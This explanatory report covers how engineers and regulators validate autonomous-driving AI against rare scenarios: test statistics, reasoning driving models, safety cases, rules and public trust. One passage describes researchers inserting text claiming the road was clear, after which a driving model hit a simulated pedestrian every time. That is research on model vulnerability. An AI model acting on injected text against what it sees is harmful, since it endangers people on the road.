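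For Area 3, the 2019 version's goal is to reduce the unknown risk "as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort". A company can't list the unknown scenarios, so it has to argue that its cars are sufficiently unlikely to meet them. Suggested methods include long road tests, tests with random inputs or rare conditions, and worst-case analysis. For each method, the company has to justify the test's length and show that the conditions represent real use. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) proposes automating part of the search. AI agents write layouts for a simulator, and any layout that makes the navigation software break a safety limit goes to engineers as a newly discovered Area 3 scenario.

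The 2022 version of the standard requires a company to set a limit on the remaining risk and show that the risk from unknown dangerous scenarios doesn't exceed it (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*). In the standard's example, an emergency braking system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The company then uses the Poisson distribution to convert this limit into a test-driving distance, which is impractically long for highly automated cars.

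Betschinske and colleagues examined the proposed ways to shorten the distance, found gaps in all of them, and concluded that no alternative could fully replace driving on real roads. The car-parts maker Continental funded the work and would have benefited from a shorter distance, which makes their conclusion more convincing.

The Good-Turing estimate can provide the missing limit only if each known kind of scenario is either safe in every variant or already recognised as unsafe. In that case, the unseen mass includes everything in Areas 3 and 4. If engineers mark a kind as safe after testing one variant, another variant may still be dangerous, and the estimate will not include it.

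### Michigan's competency test

Besides estimating Autoware's crash rate, Liu and colleagues tested it on 14 driving skills, which they call behavioural competencies. The skills relate to head-on, angle, rear-end and sideswipe collisions and crashes with pedestrians, which together made up 63.3% of the crashes reported in Washtenaw County, Michigan, in 2021. The test didn't cover every crash of these types. For example, a car that slid on ice into the one ahead would count as a rear-end crash, but the test included no ice. The researchers acknowledge that the 14 skills may not represent all city driving.

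For each skill, they selected 33 to 99 test cases. To test responses to a car cutting in, for example, they took 11,701 real cut-ins from a public dataset and described each by the gap between the cars and their difference in speed. They graded candidate cases by how hard the driver behind would have to brake, excluded the trivial and impossible ones, and chose more from the most dangerous part of the range. They ran each case three times in the simulator because the software doesn't always respond the same way. A collision in any run counted as a fail.

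Autoware passed six of the 14 skills. Ten of the skills form natural pairs, though the pairing is this report's judgement, not the researchers'. Each percentage is the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| Situation | One variant | The other variant |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle drifts into the lane | Same direction: passed, 0% | Oncoming: failed, 71% |
| A person crosses the road | At a crosswalk: passed, 0% | Elsewhere: failed, 79% |
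| Left turn | Autoware turns: failed, 3% | Other vehicle turns: failed, 56% |
| Right turn | Other vehicle turns: failed, 3% | Autoware turns: failed, 32% |
| Joining a roundabout | Autoware joins: failed, 7% | Other vehicle joins: failed, 46% |

A team with a single entry for "person crossing the road" could have tested 50 cases at a crosswalk, seen no collisions and marked the entry as covered. Yet the same software would have hit people in about four out of five runs away from a crosswalk. Autoware may have a special rule for crosswalks on its map and nothing as good elsewhere. The car has to avoid the person in both situations, so even the rule of separating cases that need different responses might not have separated these two. Engineers also need to know which cases the software treats differently, which outside testers usually don't know.

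A pass does provide some evidence about other cases of the same variant. If the dangerous cases made up 10% of the range of gaps and speeds, 36 cases chosen at random would miss them all only about 2% of the time. If they made up 1%, the 36 cases would miss them all about 70% of the time. Drawing more cases from the dangerous end improves the chance of finding failures if they are there, but it would not help much with a fault as narrow as the one that left Autoware stuck at the small roundabout.

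Low failure rates are also easy to miss. When Autoware turned left across traffic, it collided in about 7 of 273 runs. At that rate, if the runs were independent, Autoware would have had about a 46% chance of passing a 30-run test without a collision.

A team can measure how well a pass on one variant predicts a pass on a similar one by setting some variants aside, testing the rest, and then checking the predictions against the variants it set aside. The prediction would have been wrong in both of the Michigan pairs where Autoware passed one variant, because it failed the other.

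## Can models that reason cope with situations they have never met?

In the Michigan tests, Autoware avoided everyone at crosswalks but usually hit people who crossed elsewhere, so its developers have to anticipate and handle each case separately. Some researchers hope that a model with general knowledge could work out what to do in a case nobody has listed. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ball rolling into the street. A driver who has never seen this happen would still slow down, because a child may run after the ball. A model that has learned about balls and children from ordinary text and pictures might make the same inference, even without a driving recording of such an event.

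The case for scaling driving data depends on models combining skills learned from other driving. The reasoning hypothesis is that they can also use knowledge from outside driving. The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) introduced its Alpamayo models in January to tackle the long tail through reasoning. Mobileye's Meteor relies more on listing cases, since it works through one class of failure at a time. Engineers can leave much of the long tail unlisted if the hypothesis is right, but otherwise a model may describe an unfamiliar scene sensibly and still drive badly.

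### From video to a planned path

Alpamayo 2 Super is a vision-language-action model, a type of model that takes in images and text and outputs driving actions, often with written reasoning. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* lists August 4, 2026 as the release date of its weights, the trained parameters. It combines a reasoner with 32 billion parameters and an "action expert" with 2 billion. According to NVIDIA, the reasoner takes in video from up to seven cameras, the car's recent motion and text such as a route instruction. It then writes a short explanation of the reason for a driving decision, such as slowing down because a lorry blocks the lane. The action expert produces the car's path for the next few seconds.

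As the reasoner processes the images and writes each word, it stores intermediate results. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that in the Alpamayo design, the action expert uses all of these results. It starts with random numbers and turns them into a path in small steps. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, write each step as

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt × v(xₖ, tₖ, C),

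where xₖ is the unfinished path after k steps, Δt is the size of a step, tₖ is the progress so far, C is the stored results and v is the rate of change that the network calculates. Suppose one number in the path starts at −2 and should end at 3. A well-trained network would make v equal to 5, and ten steps of 0.1 would each add 0.5.

C includes the images as well as the reasoning text, so the action expert can produce a good or bad path whether or not the text is right.

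### Scoring plans for rare scenes

Developers test many such models on WOD-E2E, the long-tail dataset that Xu and colleagues selected from Waymo's logs. It contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, in 11 categories that include construction, cyclists and debris. Xu and colleagues put such situations at 0.03% of driving, which their published mileage supports, but Waymo's web page for a related contest, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives a figure of less than 0.003%.

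A model receives camera images, recent motion data and a command to go left, right or straight on, and has to plan the car's path for the next five seconds. Human raters have already scored three possible paths for each scene. Each path starts with 10 points and loses two for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or poor progress. Raters can deduct more when several problems occur together.

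A planned path that stays close enough to a rated one gets the same score. Farther away, the score falls to

s × 0.1^(d − 1),

where s is the raters' score and d is the distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance. Above about 25 mph, the permitted distance after five seconds is 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthways, and d uses whichever ratio is larger. A path 2.2 metres to the side of one rated 10 would therefore score about 6. The best match among the three rated paths counts, and a path far from all of them scores 4.

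This minimum makes an average hard to interpret. A model that matched a perfect path in two-thirds of the scenes and turned the wrong way in the rest would average 8.

The best published score is 8.135, which Seo and Joa reported in October 2026. They used Alpamayo 1.5, a smaller predecessor of Alpamayo 2 Super, and adjusted how strongly its written reasoning influenced each path. The previous best was 8.079. In November, *SWIFT* (2026) reported 8.005 and *NativeDrive* (2026) reported 7.86. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the leaderboard is still open, so unpublished entries may have scored higher. The table compares some models that write out their reasoning with some that don't.

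| System | Writes reasoning before planning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.54 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.56 |
| HMVLM | Yes | 7.74 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.78 |
| Poutine | Yes | 7.99 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with Seo and Joa's adjustment | Yes | 8.14 |

The two highest-scoring models in the table write out their reasoning, but the scores of models that do this overlap with the scores of those that don't, and the models also differ in their training. Poutine's developers used the benchmark score as a reward during training, which Xu and colleagues consider a major reason for its gain.

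Seo and Joa measured the reasoning's effect more directly by changing its influence within one model. On 358 validation scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 8.24 with its normal settings, 8.14 when the reasoning had a quarter of its normal influence, and 7.97 when it had double. The reasoning helped a little on average, but increasing its influence did not help further.

### When the reasoning and the path disagree

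*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* compares models' written reasoning with the paths they plan. Its dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains expert reasoning and 1,000 nine-second scenarios from Germany, including road closures, accidents, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. The researchers extract a steering action and a speed action from a model's reasoning for each of two periods, then check whether the planned path matches these four actions.

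All four actions matched in only 3–50% of scenarios, depending on the model. Alpamayo 2 planned the best paths of the ten models tested, yet all four of its actions matched in only 14% of scenarios. Requiring all four to match is a strict standard. 56% of Alpamayo 2's individual actions matched, and at that rate all four would match only about 10% of the time if the matches were independent. Mismatches were also common when three general-purpose models reasoned in Spanish or Chinese, with all four actions matching in 21–42% of scenarios.

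When the reasoning and the path disagreed, the reasoning was usually better for eight of the ten models. For example, a model might correctly write that it should slow down and steer left around a closure, then plan to continue straight ahead at the same speed. Using a simple model of the car's motion to carry out the written actions improved the scores of all eight. For the other two, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, the written actions were better in only 46% and 38% of disagreements.

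The same study provides some evidence that models that reason can generalise. It scores paths from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert. Alpamayo 2 averaged 5.06 and Alpamayo 1.5 averaged 4.69, while three models without reasoning averaged between 2.74 and 3.52. However, AutoVLA, which also reasons, averaged only 3.13.

The Alpamayo models' advantage may not come from their written reasoning. When the researchers hid the text from the action expert, Alpamayo 2's average rose slightly to 5.10 and Alpamayo 1.5's to 4.81. The advantage could instead come from a larger model, better driving data or general knowledge gained before training on driving. Comparing finished models can't separate these explanations.

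### Does the text affect the driving?

A plausible explanation can accompany an action without causing it. Researchers can test for a causal link by changing the text while keeping the images the same. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models this way. Changing the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's text moved its path 14–19% as far as blanking the cameras did. For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text made more difference than its meaning. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler had an effect of about 16%, while changing its meaning had an average effect of only about 3%.

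The researchers also checked whether each path ended on the side named in the text. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo 1.5's did in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. This result may understate how well Alpamayo's paths match its text, because the text can describe a small nudge within the lane, and a gentle bend in the road could put the end of the path on the other side.

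Even close agreement between a model's reasoning and its actions doesn't prove that the reasoning text causes the actions. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, found that ORION's actions generally agreed with its reasoning more often than Alpamayo 1.5's did. One text made ORION plan to travel less far. When the researchers replaced that text with the word "depicts" repeated over and over, the planned distance shortened by almost twice as much as it had with the original text.

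Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of its text. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb in a simulator and inserted text stating that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car had always stopped without this text, but with it the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. The same text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

These crashes seem to conflict with the KITScenes finding that Alpamayo plans about equally well without its text. Perhaps removing the text changes little when it agrees with the images, but text that contradicts them can still alter the path. The Uber tests also used a simulator whose images were unlike Alpamayo's training data, which Nguyen and colleagues think probably increased the text's influence. If so, the text may have the most influence in unfamiliar scenes, where good reasoning would be most useful and mistakes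 most harmful.

### Invented details and slow answers

Models also make reasoning mistakes that no one has inserted. In the Uber tests with pedestrians, ORION's reasoning described things that weren't there 60–72% of the time, compared with 3–21% for the Alpamayo models. On an empty suburban route, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials, and its reasoning described speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When the researchers inserted text telling it to accelerate, it completed the route every time.

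The results on real camera images were more encouraging. When Manalu and colleagues erased an object that a model had given as a reason for its action, the new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, but the new path did not always match the new reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off in how strongly a model's written reasoning influences the car's path. If the influence is strong, the car can stop for an animal that the model invented. Reducing the influence makes the car less vulnerable to such errors, but engineers then can't rely on the text to explain what the car did.

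Reasoning also takes time, because the model produces its text one piece at a time. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) identifies reasoning as the main cause of delay in that model, followed by the steps that produce the path. If an explanation had 40 pieces and each took 20 milliseconds, the text alone would take 0.8 seconds, during which a car travelling at 30 mph would cover about 11 metres. Yu and colleagues consider the conflict between slow reasoning and split-second vehicle control unresolved.

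One response is to use a smaller model. NVIDIA suggests using Alpamayo 2 Super to train compact models that can run inside a vehicle. Another is to plan the path before writing the explanation. OneVL, one of the models in the KITScenes tests, plans from internal reasoning that it never writes out, and a separate component writes the explanation. The car then doesn't have to wait for the explanation, but the explanation no longer contributes to the decision.

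### Letting the model drive

WOD-E2E and KITScenes score a planned path against recorded driving, and the plan never affects what happens next. In NVIDIA's example, when a car changes lanes in a replay, the vehicle beside it may continue along its recorded path, although a real driver might brake or swerve. Small errors also can't build up, because each new scene starts from where the recorded car was.

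Xu and colleagues tested their score in a simulator in which other road users could react. The path with the best score was also the best on the simulator's safety and progress measures 82% of the time, compared with 51% when paths were ranked by the usual measure, distance from the recorded path. This is good evidence that the human ratings are useful. But the simulated car followed paths that the raters had already scored, so the test did not show whether a model could recover from its own mistakes.

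Seo and Joa let Alpamayo 1.5 drive in 300 simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. Each ten-second run counted as a pass if the car stayed on the road and didn't cause a collision.

| Influence of the written reasoning | Runs passed | Collisions the car caused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 243 | 21 |
| Normal | 252 | 13 |
| Adjusted at each step | 262 | 7 |

These results are more favourable to reasoning than the replay tests. On recorded scenes in the same simulator, removing the reasoning had reduced the error in the planned paths by 3.3%. When the model drove, it had more collisions without the reasoning. A replay test can therefore miss a benefit of reasoning as well as a danger. But with only one run per scene, the difference between 243 and 252 passes could be chance.

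Even the best version failed in about one run in eight. The model also made a new plan only every 2.5 seconds, and a car at 30 mph covers about 34 metres in that time. If a scooter fell over just after the model had made a plan, the car would not respond until the next one.

The larger Alpamayo 2 Super scored 1.50 in NVIDIA's simulated driving test, compared with 1.37 for Alpamayo 1.5, but the margins of error were 0.13 and 0.10, so the improvement is uncertain. On recorded scenes, the best of its six proposed paths was off by an average of 0.911 metres, almost the same as the smaller model's 0.916. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes software that lets models train in simulations where their actions affect what happens next. None of these studies tested a model on public roads, so they don't show how often a car using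 one would crash in service.

### Generalising or listing cases

Neither benchmark shows that a model can handle a situation it has never met. WOD-E2E's 2,037 training segments come from the same long-tail collection as its test segments, although some test scenes are from cities absent from the training data. The models tested on KITScenes were not trained on that dataset, but closures and snow may have appeared in their earlier training. Large models learn from so much text and video that outsiders usually can't tell which situations are new to a model.

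If a model can generalise, its developers need fewer training examples of each rare situation, but they still need a varied set of situations to measure how often its reasoning fails. If a model handled 300 new situations without a failure, and these were a representative sample of the situations cars meet, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 1%. The sample wouldn't have to include every kind of situation. Developers would have to keep replacing the test cases, because a case is no longer new once they have used it to correct the model.

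The cyclone experiments suggest a more direct test. Researchers could train one driving model with flooded roads and another without them, then test both in simulated floods. They would also have to remove floods from the second model's general training text and pictures to find out whether it could work out the danger from other knowledge. If they removed floods only from the driving recordings, the test would show whether a model that knows about floods can use that knowledge to stop a car.

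## What do regulators and the public ask for before they rely on these systems?

Some doubt remains about untested cases, whether engineers list rare situations one by one or rely on a model to reason about them. A growing number of regulators ask companies to address that doubt in a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

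### A small safety case

Suppose a company wants to show that its robotaxis are safe around school buses in one city. It might claim that once a car has stopped for a school bus, the car always waits until the bus turns off its signals.

To support this, the company argues that the car can detect the signals from every position where the law requires it to stop, and that no other rule in the software can override the decision to wait. As evidence, it runs 3,000 simulated encounters with different buses, angles and lighting, and the car never moves off early. It repeats the tests on every new version of the software.

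If the simulated encounters resemble real ones, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1% per encounter. At that rate, a fleet that met 2,000 stopped buses a week would drive past two of them, so the evidence doesn't justify saying "always". The company can run more tests or make a weaker claim, such as that a car moves off early in at most one encounter in 1,000.

More tests of the same kind won't remove doubts about situations the tests leave out. A reviewer might point out that no test included a bus with its signals hidden behind a lorry, or a remote assistant who gives the wrong answer. Safety engineers call a specific reason to doubt an argument a "defeater". The company can test for a defeater once someone has thought of it. For defeaters no one has thought of, it can only plan to notice failures early and limit the harm, perhaps by checking the buses' camera footage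 every week and, after the first violation, keeping its cars off the road during school-run hours.

### UL 4600 and Waymo's method

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, lists the topics a safety case has to address, such as risk analysis, testing and data reliability. It has no pass/fail criteria and sets no acceptable level of risk, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*. A company that followed it would have to explain how it had tested its cars around school buses, but the standard does not define an acceptable failure rate, such as one in 1,000 encounters.

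Waymo described its safety case in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria the company applies to new releases. One criterion compares the predicted crash rate with that of human drivers. Another covers stops and strandings, with targets that depend on fleet size.

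The criterion most relevant to the long tail covers scenarios with a high potential for injury. Waymo assesses how many foreseeable scenarios of this kind it has covered, how fast it is still discovering new ones, and how its software performs in them. The discovery rate serves much the same purpose as the Good-Turing estimate of unseen mass. However, Waymo prioritises these scenarios by how often they occur, with a threshold that the 2025 paper gives only as "X%", so the rarest may get the least attention. Under a separate criterion, Waymo assesses each software bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, which partly makes up for this.

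The paper contains no numerical targets, because Favarò and colleagues think industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. A safety board at Waymo makes the final decision on each release. It can approve a release with limits, such as a cap on mileage, fewer cities or a gradual rollout. No single criterion automatically decides the outcome, although single events have blocked releases.

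Everyone in this process works for Waymo, including the staff who independently review the safety case. Waymo (2025) announced in November that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited how it manages its safety case, by reading its policies and interviewing its staff. The audit found that the program followed industry guidance and an international standard. This is evidence that Waymo applies its method consistently, but TÜV SÜD did not test how the cars drive. A company can follow a sound procedure and still miss a fault like the one that caused Waymo's cars to drive past school buses.

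### Safer on average, or no unreasonable risk?

A safety case is an argument that the cars meet some standard of safety, and there are two main candidates for that standard. One is that the cars should be at least as safe as human drivers on average, which engineers call a "positive risk balance". The other is that they should pose no unreasonable risk in any foreseeable situation.

A car can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose human drivers in a city have 100 serious crashes a year, five of which injure road workers. Robotaxis then replace the drivers, and the total falls to 35, but 15 of those crashes injure road workers. Overall safety has improved greatly, but the risk to road workers has tripled.

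The case for using the average is that it counts every injury equally. Keeping these robotaxis off the road would spare ten road workers a year but lead to 75 serious crashes for other people. The average can also be measured, at least for a large fleet, whereas "unreasonable" and "foreseeable" leave a lot to judgement, and almost any failure looks foreseeable afterwards.

The case for the stricter standard is partly about fairness. Koopman and Widen accept a positive risk balance as one requirement, but they also require, among other things, that companies not shift risk onto vulnerable people and that the software not drive negligently. The law already treats human drivers this way, since a driver who passes a stopped school bus can't avoid the fine by pointing to 30 years without a crash. The case is also practical, because a company can usually repair a known fault without giving up the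 benefits of its other driving. The choice is therefore often whether to fix the risk to road workers now or later.

Favarò and colleagues call the choice between the two standards a false one and argue that companies need both kinds of evidence. Regulators also combine the two standards. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) examines the EU's 2022 rules for automated vehicles and an earlier UN regulation. Both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, then use human driving as the baseline for acceptable risk. The review finds that this leaves it unclear how to deal with anything beyond net accident statistics.

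Britain considered three safety standards for automated vehicles: a careful and competent driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. *Automated vehicles* (UK government, 2026) describes a consultation in which respondents all agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. The government has proposed the careful and competent driver as the standard. This is stricter than the average driver because it excludes drunk and distracted drivers, and it can apply to a single manoeuvre as well as to a yearly total.

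### Who requires evidence first?

Laws differ mainly in whether a company must provide evidence before its cars carry passengers or only has to respond when something goes wrong.

| Rules | Before driverless service | After a rare failure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | No federal approval of the driving software | Crash reports, investigations and recalls | In force |
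| California | Permit, safety case and minimum test mileage | Notices, targeted restrictions, loss of permit | Adopted in April 2026, with some provisions phased in |
| UN regulation | Type approval, including an audit and a safety case | Monitoring and reporting | Draft, in force in January 2027 at the earliest |
| Britain | Type approval and authorisation | Investigations, sanctions and annual reviews | Act passed in 2024, full system expected in late 2027 |

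American federal law regulates autonomous vehicles mostly after release. NHTSA has encouraged companies to publish safety self-assessments for almost a decade, but it doesn't approve or comment on them, and most are general descriptions, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026). Companies must report crashes and safety defects, but a recall can correct a rare fault only after it has appeared on the road.

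California requires a safety case in advance, covering at least 14 areas. Its Department of Motor Vehicles evaluates each one and can bring in outside experts. Companies objected that this went further than the UL 4600 standard, but the department kept the requirement. Before granting a permit for commercial service, the department must be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define.

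The minimum mileage requirement is a much weaker test. A company must drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service with ordinary cars. At the rate in Waymo's logs, those 100,000 miles would include about 30 miles of long-tail driving. Even if nobody suffered a serious injury, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate would be 30 serious crashes per million miles, about 140 times the human rate in Waymo's benchmark. The requirement can keep out a car that often fails in ordinary traffic, but evidence about rare cases has to come from the rest of the safety case.

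The California DMV explains that after a failure it can limit a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather in which it operates, so it doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and closing the whole service. The November 2026 ban on Waymo's freeway driving, which followed repeated entries into work zones, left its service on surface streets running. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work, according to CBS News. The company therefore has to supply evidence about a particular kind of rare situation.

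Police in California can also send a company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. These notices can record failures that hurt nobody. The rules may change, because the Teamsters union has promised to sue and some state and federal politicians want to overturn them.

### The UN and British rules

The UN's vehicle-standards forum approved rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. Manufacturers will have to show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Auditors will examine how the company manages safety throughout the system's life. A company that relies on simulation will have to show that its simulator is credible, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of evidence about rare events. Monitoring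 will continue after the cars go into service.

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* compares two ways countries can adopt the rules. Under one treaty, they write the requirements into national law and can let manufacturers certify their own cars. Under the other, an authority approves each type of vehicle, and other participating countries recognise the approval. So even where the technical requirements are the same, whether anyone outside the company checks a car before release may depend on the country.

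The type-approval regulation is still a draft, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. A United Nations (2026) notice dated July 30 gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to decide whether a car can drive itself safely and legally before it does so on public roads. The ten draft principles that will guide this decision include obeying temporary restrictions at roadworks, following instructions from emergency services and avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. The consultation on them closed on September 9, 2026, and the full system should start in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

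The British government proposes to assess how self-driving cars behave, partly with a framework adapted from the one that driving examiners use. An assessor could then fail a car for driving between cones towards a road crew, even if it had never hurt anyone. The government decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Trials in Britain are too small to show whether a car meets such a target, and collision figures arrive only after the cars are in use.

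A driving test works for people because someone who drives well for 40 minutes can usually cope with an unfamiliar situation too. That inference is riskier for software. An examiner who watched Autoware only at crosswalks would have missed how badly it did elsewhere. The British government expects cars that show careful and competent behaviour to improve road safety overall. Whether they do depends on assessors testing enough unusual behaviour and on later monitoring.

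### Traffic signals, cameras and flood warnings

These rules are for vehicles, and UL 4600 covers only autonomous systems that move. A learned traffic-signal controller could therefore go into service without a safety case.

The EU's AI Act covers some of this gap. It classes AI used as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic as high-risk. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must manage its risks, test it, keep records and allow for human oversight. For this category, providers assess for themselves whether the system complies, and they must report serious incidents after it is on the market. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

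The term "safety component" may not cover some signal controllers. The Act's introduction describes these components as systems that directly protect people or infrastructure but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Software that detects a dangerous signal fault seems to fit this description better than software that times green lights to shorten queues, although bad timing can also delay an ambulance.

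The EU AI Act's direct requirements largely don't apply to driverless cars because the EU has separate vehicle rules. Under the Act, police may use live face recognition in public places only for certain serious purposes. Its list of high-risk uses doesn't name gun-detection cameras or flood forecasting, even though both have the problems with rare events described earlier. A city that buys such a system can write requirements into the contract, including a count of false alarms and a test on events left out of the training data.

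### How the public judges safety

Britain's Department for Transport commissioned six workshops in three places to gauge public views of the careful and competent standard. Participants gave it moderate support, and were more accepting once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's standard. They described good driving more in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, than crash statistics. Because people in such workshops discuss the subject before giving their views, the results show how people reason about safety but not how many people nationally would trust a driverless car.

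In an earlier British consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the standard and 39% opposed it, but people who choose to answer consultations may have unusually strong views. The government also cites a survey by DG Cities, which found that messages about the cars' safety features persuaded people more than messages about human error. This is a problem for companies whose main argument is that human drivers are worse.

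In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman predicts that after each dramatic crash, people will ask whether a human driver would have done better. According to an interview in Autonomous Vehicle International, every picture of a less serious mistake also damages trust, because companies have told the public that robotaxis won't make stupid errors. The interview also notes that Cruise had to stop operating after its car dragged a pedestrian, although the company claimed a better safety record than human drivers.

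California's regulators concluded that Cruise had been less than truthful about what happened in its crash, so the case doesn't show how much trust a company would lose from a crash alone. The reaction to Waymo has been milder. After its cars killed pets, Waymo published more about how its software works. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) describes this as another attempt to build trust beyond the company's safety statistics. A year later, Waymo was still providing over half a million trips a week. That figure shows that many people are willing to ride, but it doesn't measure how many have decided not to.

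### When a foolish mistake should reduce trust

A mistake that any person would avoid can be reasonable grounds for losing trust, even if it adds little to the average risk. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a car's software has a serious gap in how it handles school buses. They then see the car drive past a school bus that has its lights flashing. If this is 20 times as likely with the gap as without it, the odds that the gap exists rise from 1:9 to 20:9, and the probability rises from 10% to 69%.

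If the same person had heard that a motorcyclist ran into the back of the car, the probability would have stayed at about 10%, because that crash is equally likely with or without the gap. The motorcycle crash may have caused far more harm, but the school bus incident is better evidence about the software. That evidence also applies to every car with the same software, whereas one human driver's carelessness is weak evidence about other drivers.

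The number of such incidents is a less reliable guide, because it also rises as the fleet grows. At half a million trips a week, a mistake made once in 100,000 trips would cause about five incidents a week, and passengers could film all of them.

A strong reaction is also more justified when the failure continues after a repair. The first school bus incident showed that Waymo's software had a fault. Later incidents also cast doubt on the company's ability to find and fix such faults, which is central to its safety case.

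### The cost of waiting

Requiring more than careful and competent driving can delay self-driving cars that would already prevent injuries. The British government makes this argument against a higher standard, but does not estimate the injuries a delay would cause.

Waymo's figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that suspending its fleet for a year would cause about 42 more serious-injury crashes if people drove all the same miles instead. At four million miles a week, the fleet would drive 208 million miles in a year. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 44 such crashes at the benchmark rate, and Waymo's cars about two at their past rate. But some of the miles are empty trips between passengers that no human driver would make. If these were half the mileage, the increase would be about 20 crashes, and it would be smaller still if some passengers took a train.

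The estimate can't be applied to freeways, because Waymo has no separate safety comparison for them, so nobody can yet calculate whether California's freeway ban prevents more injuries than it causes. Nobody can calculate this for delaying a new company with little mileage either, because the injuries caused by the delay depend on how much safer its cars are than human drivers, and the company hasn't yet shown that they are safer.

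An early release can also delay a better one. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 serious crashes a year on the roads in question. A company could replace them now with cars that are 20% safer, or wait five years for cars that are 80% safer. If the technology improves at the same pace either way, releasing the cars now prevents 1,000 crashes over the five years. But if a notorious failure turned the public against the cars and held up the better version by two years, the delay would lead to 1,200 more crashes, and the early release would have done more harm than good. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why a regulator who cares only about the total number of injuries might still act on a failure that has hurt nobody.
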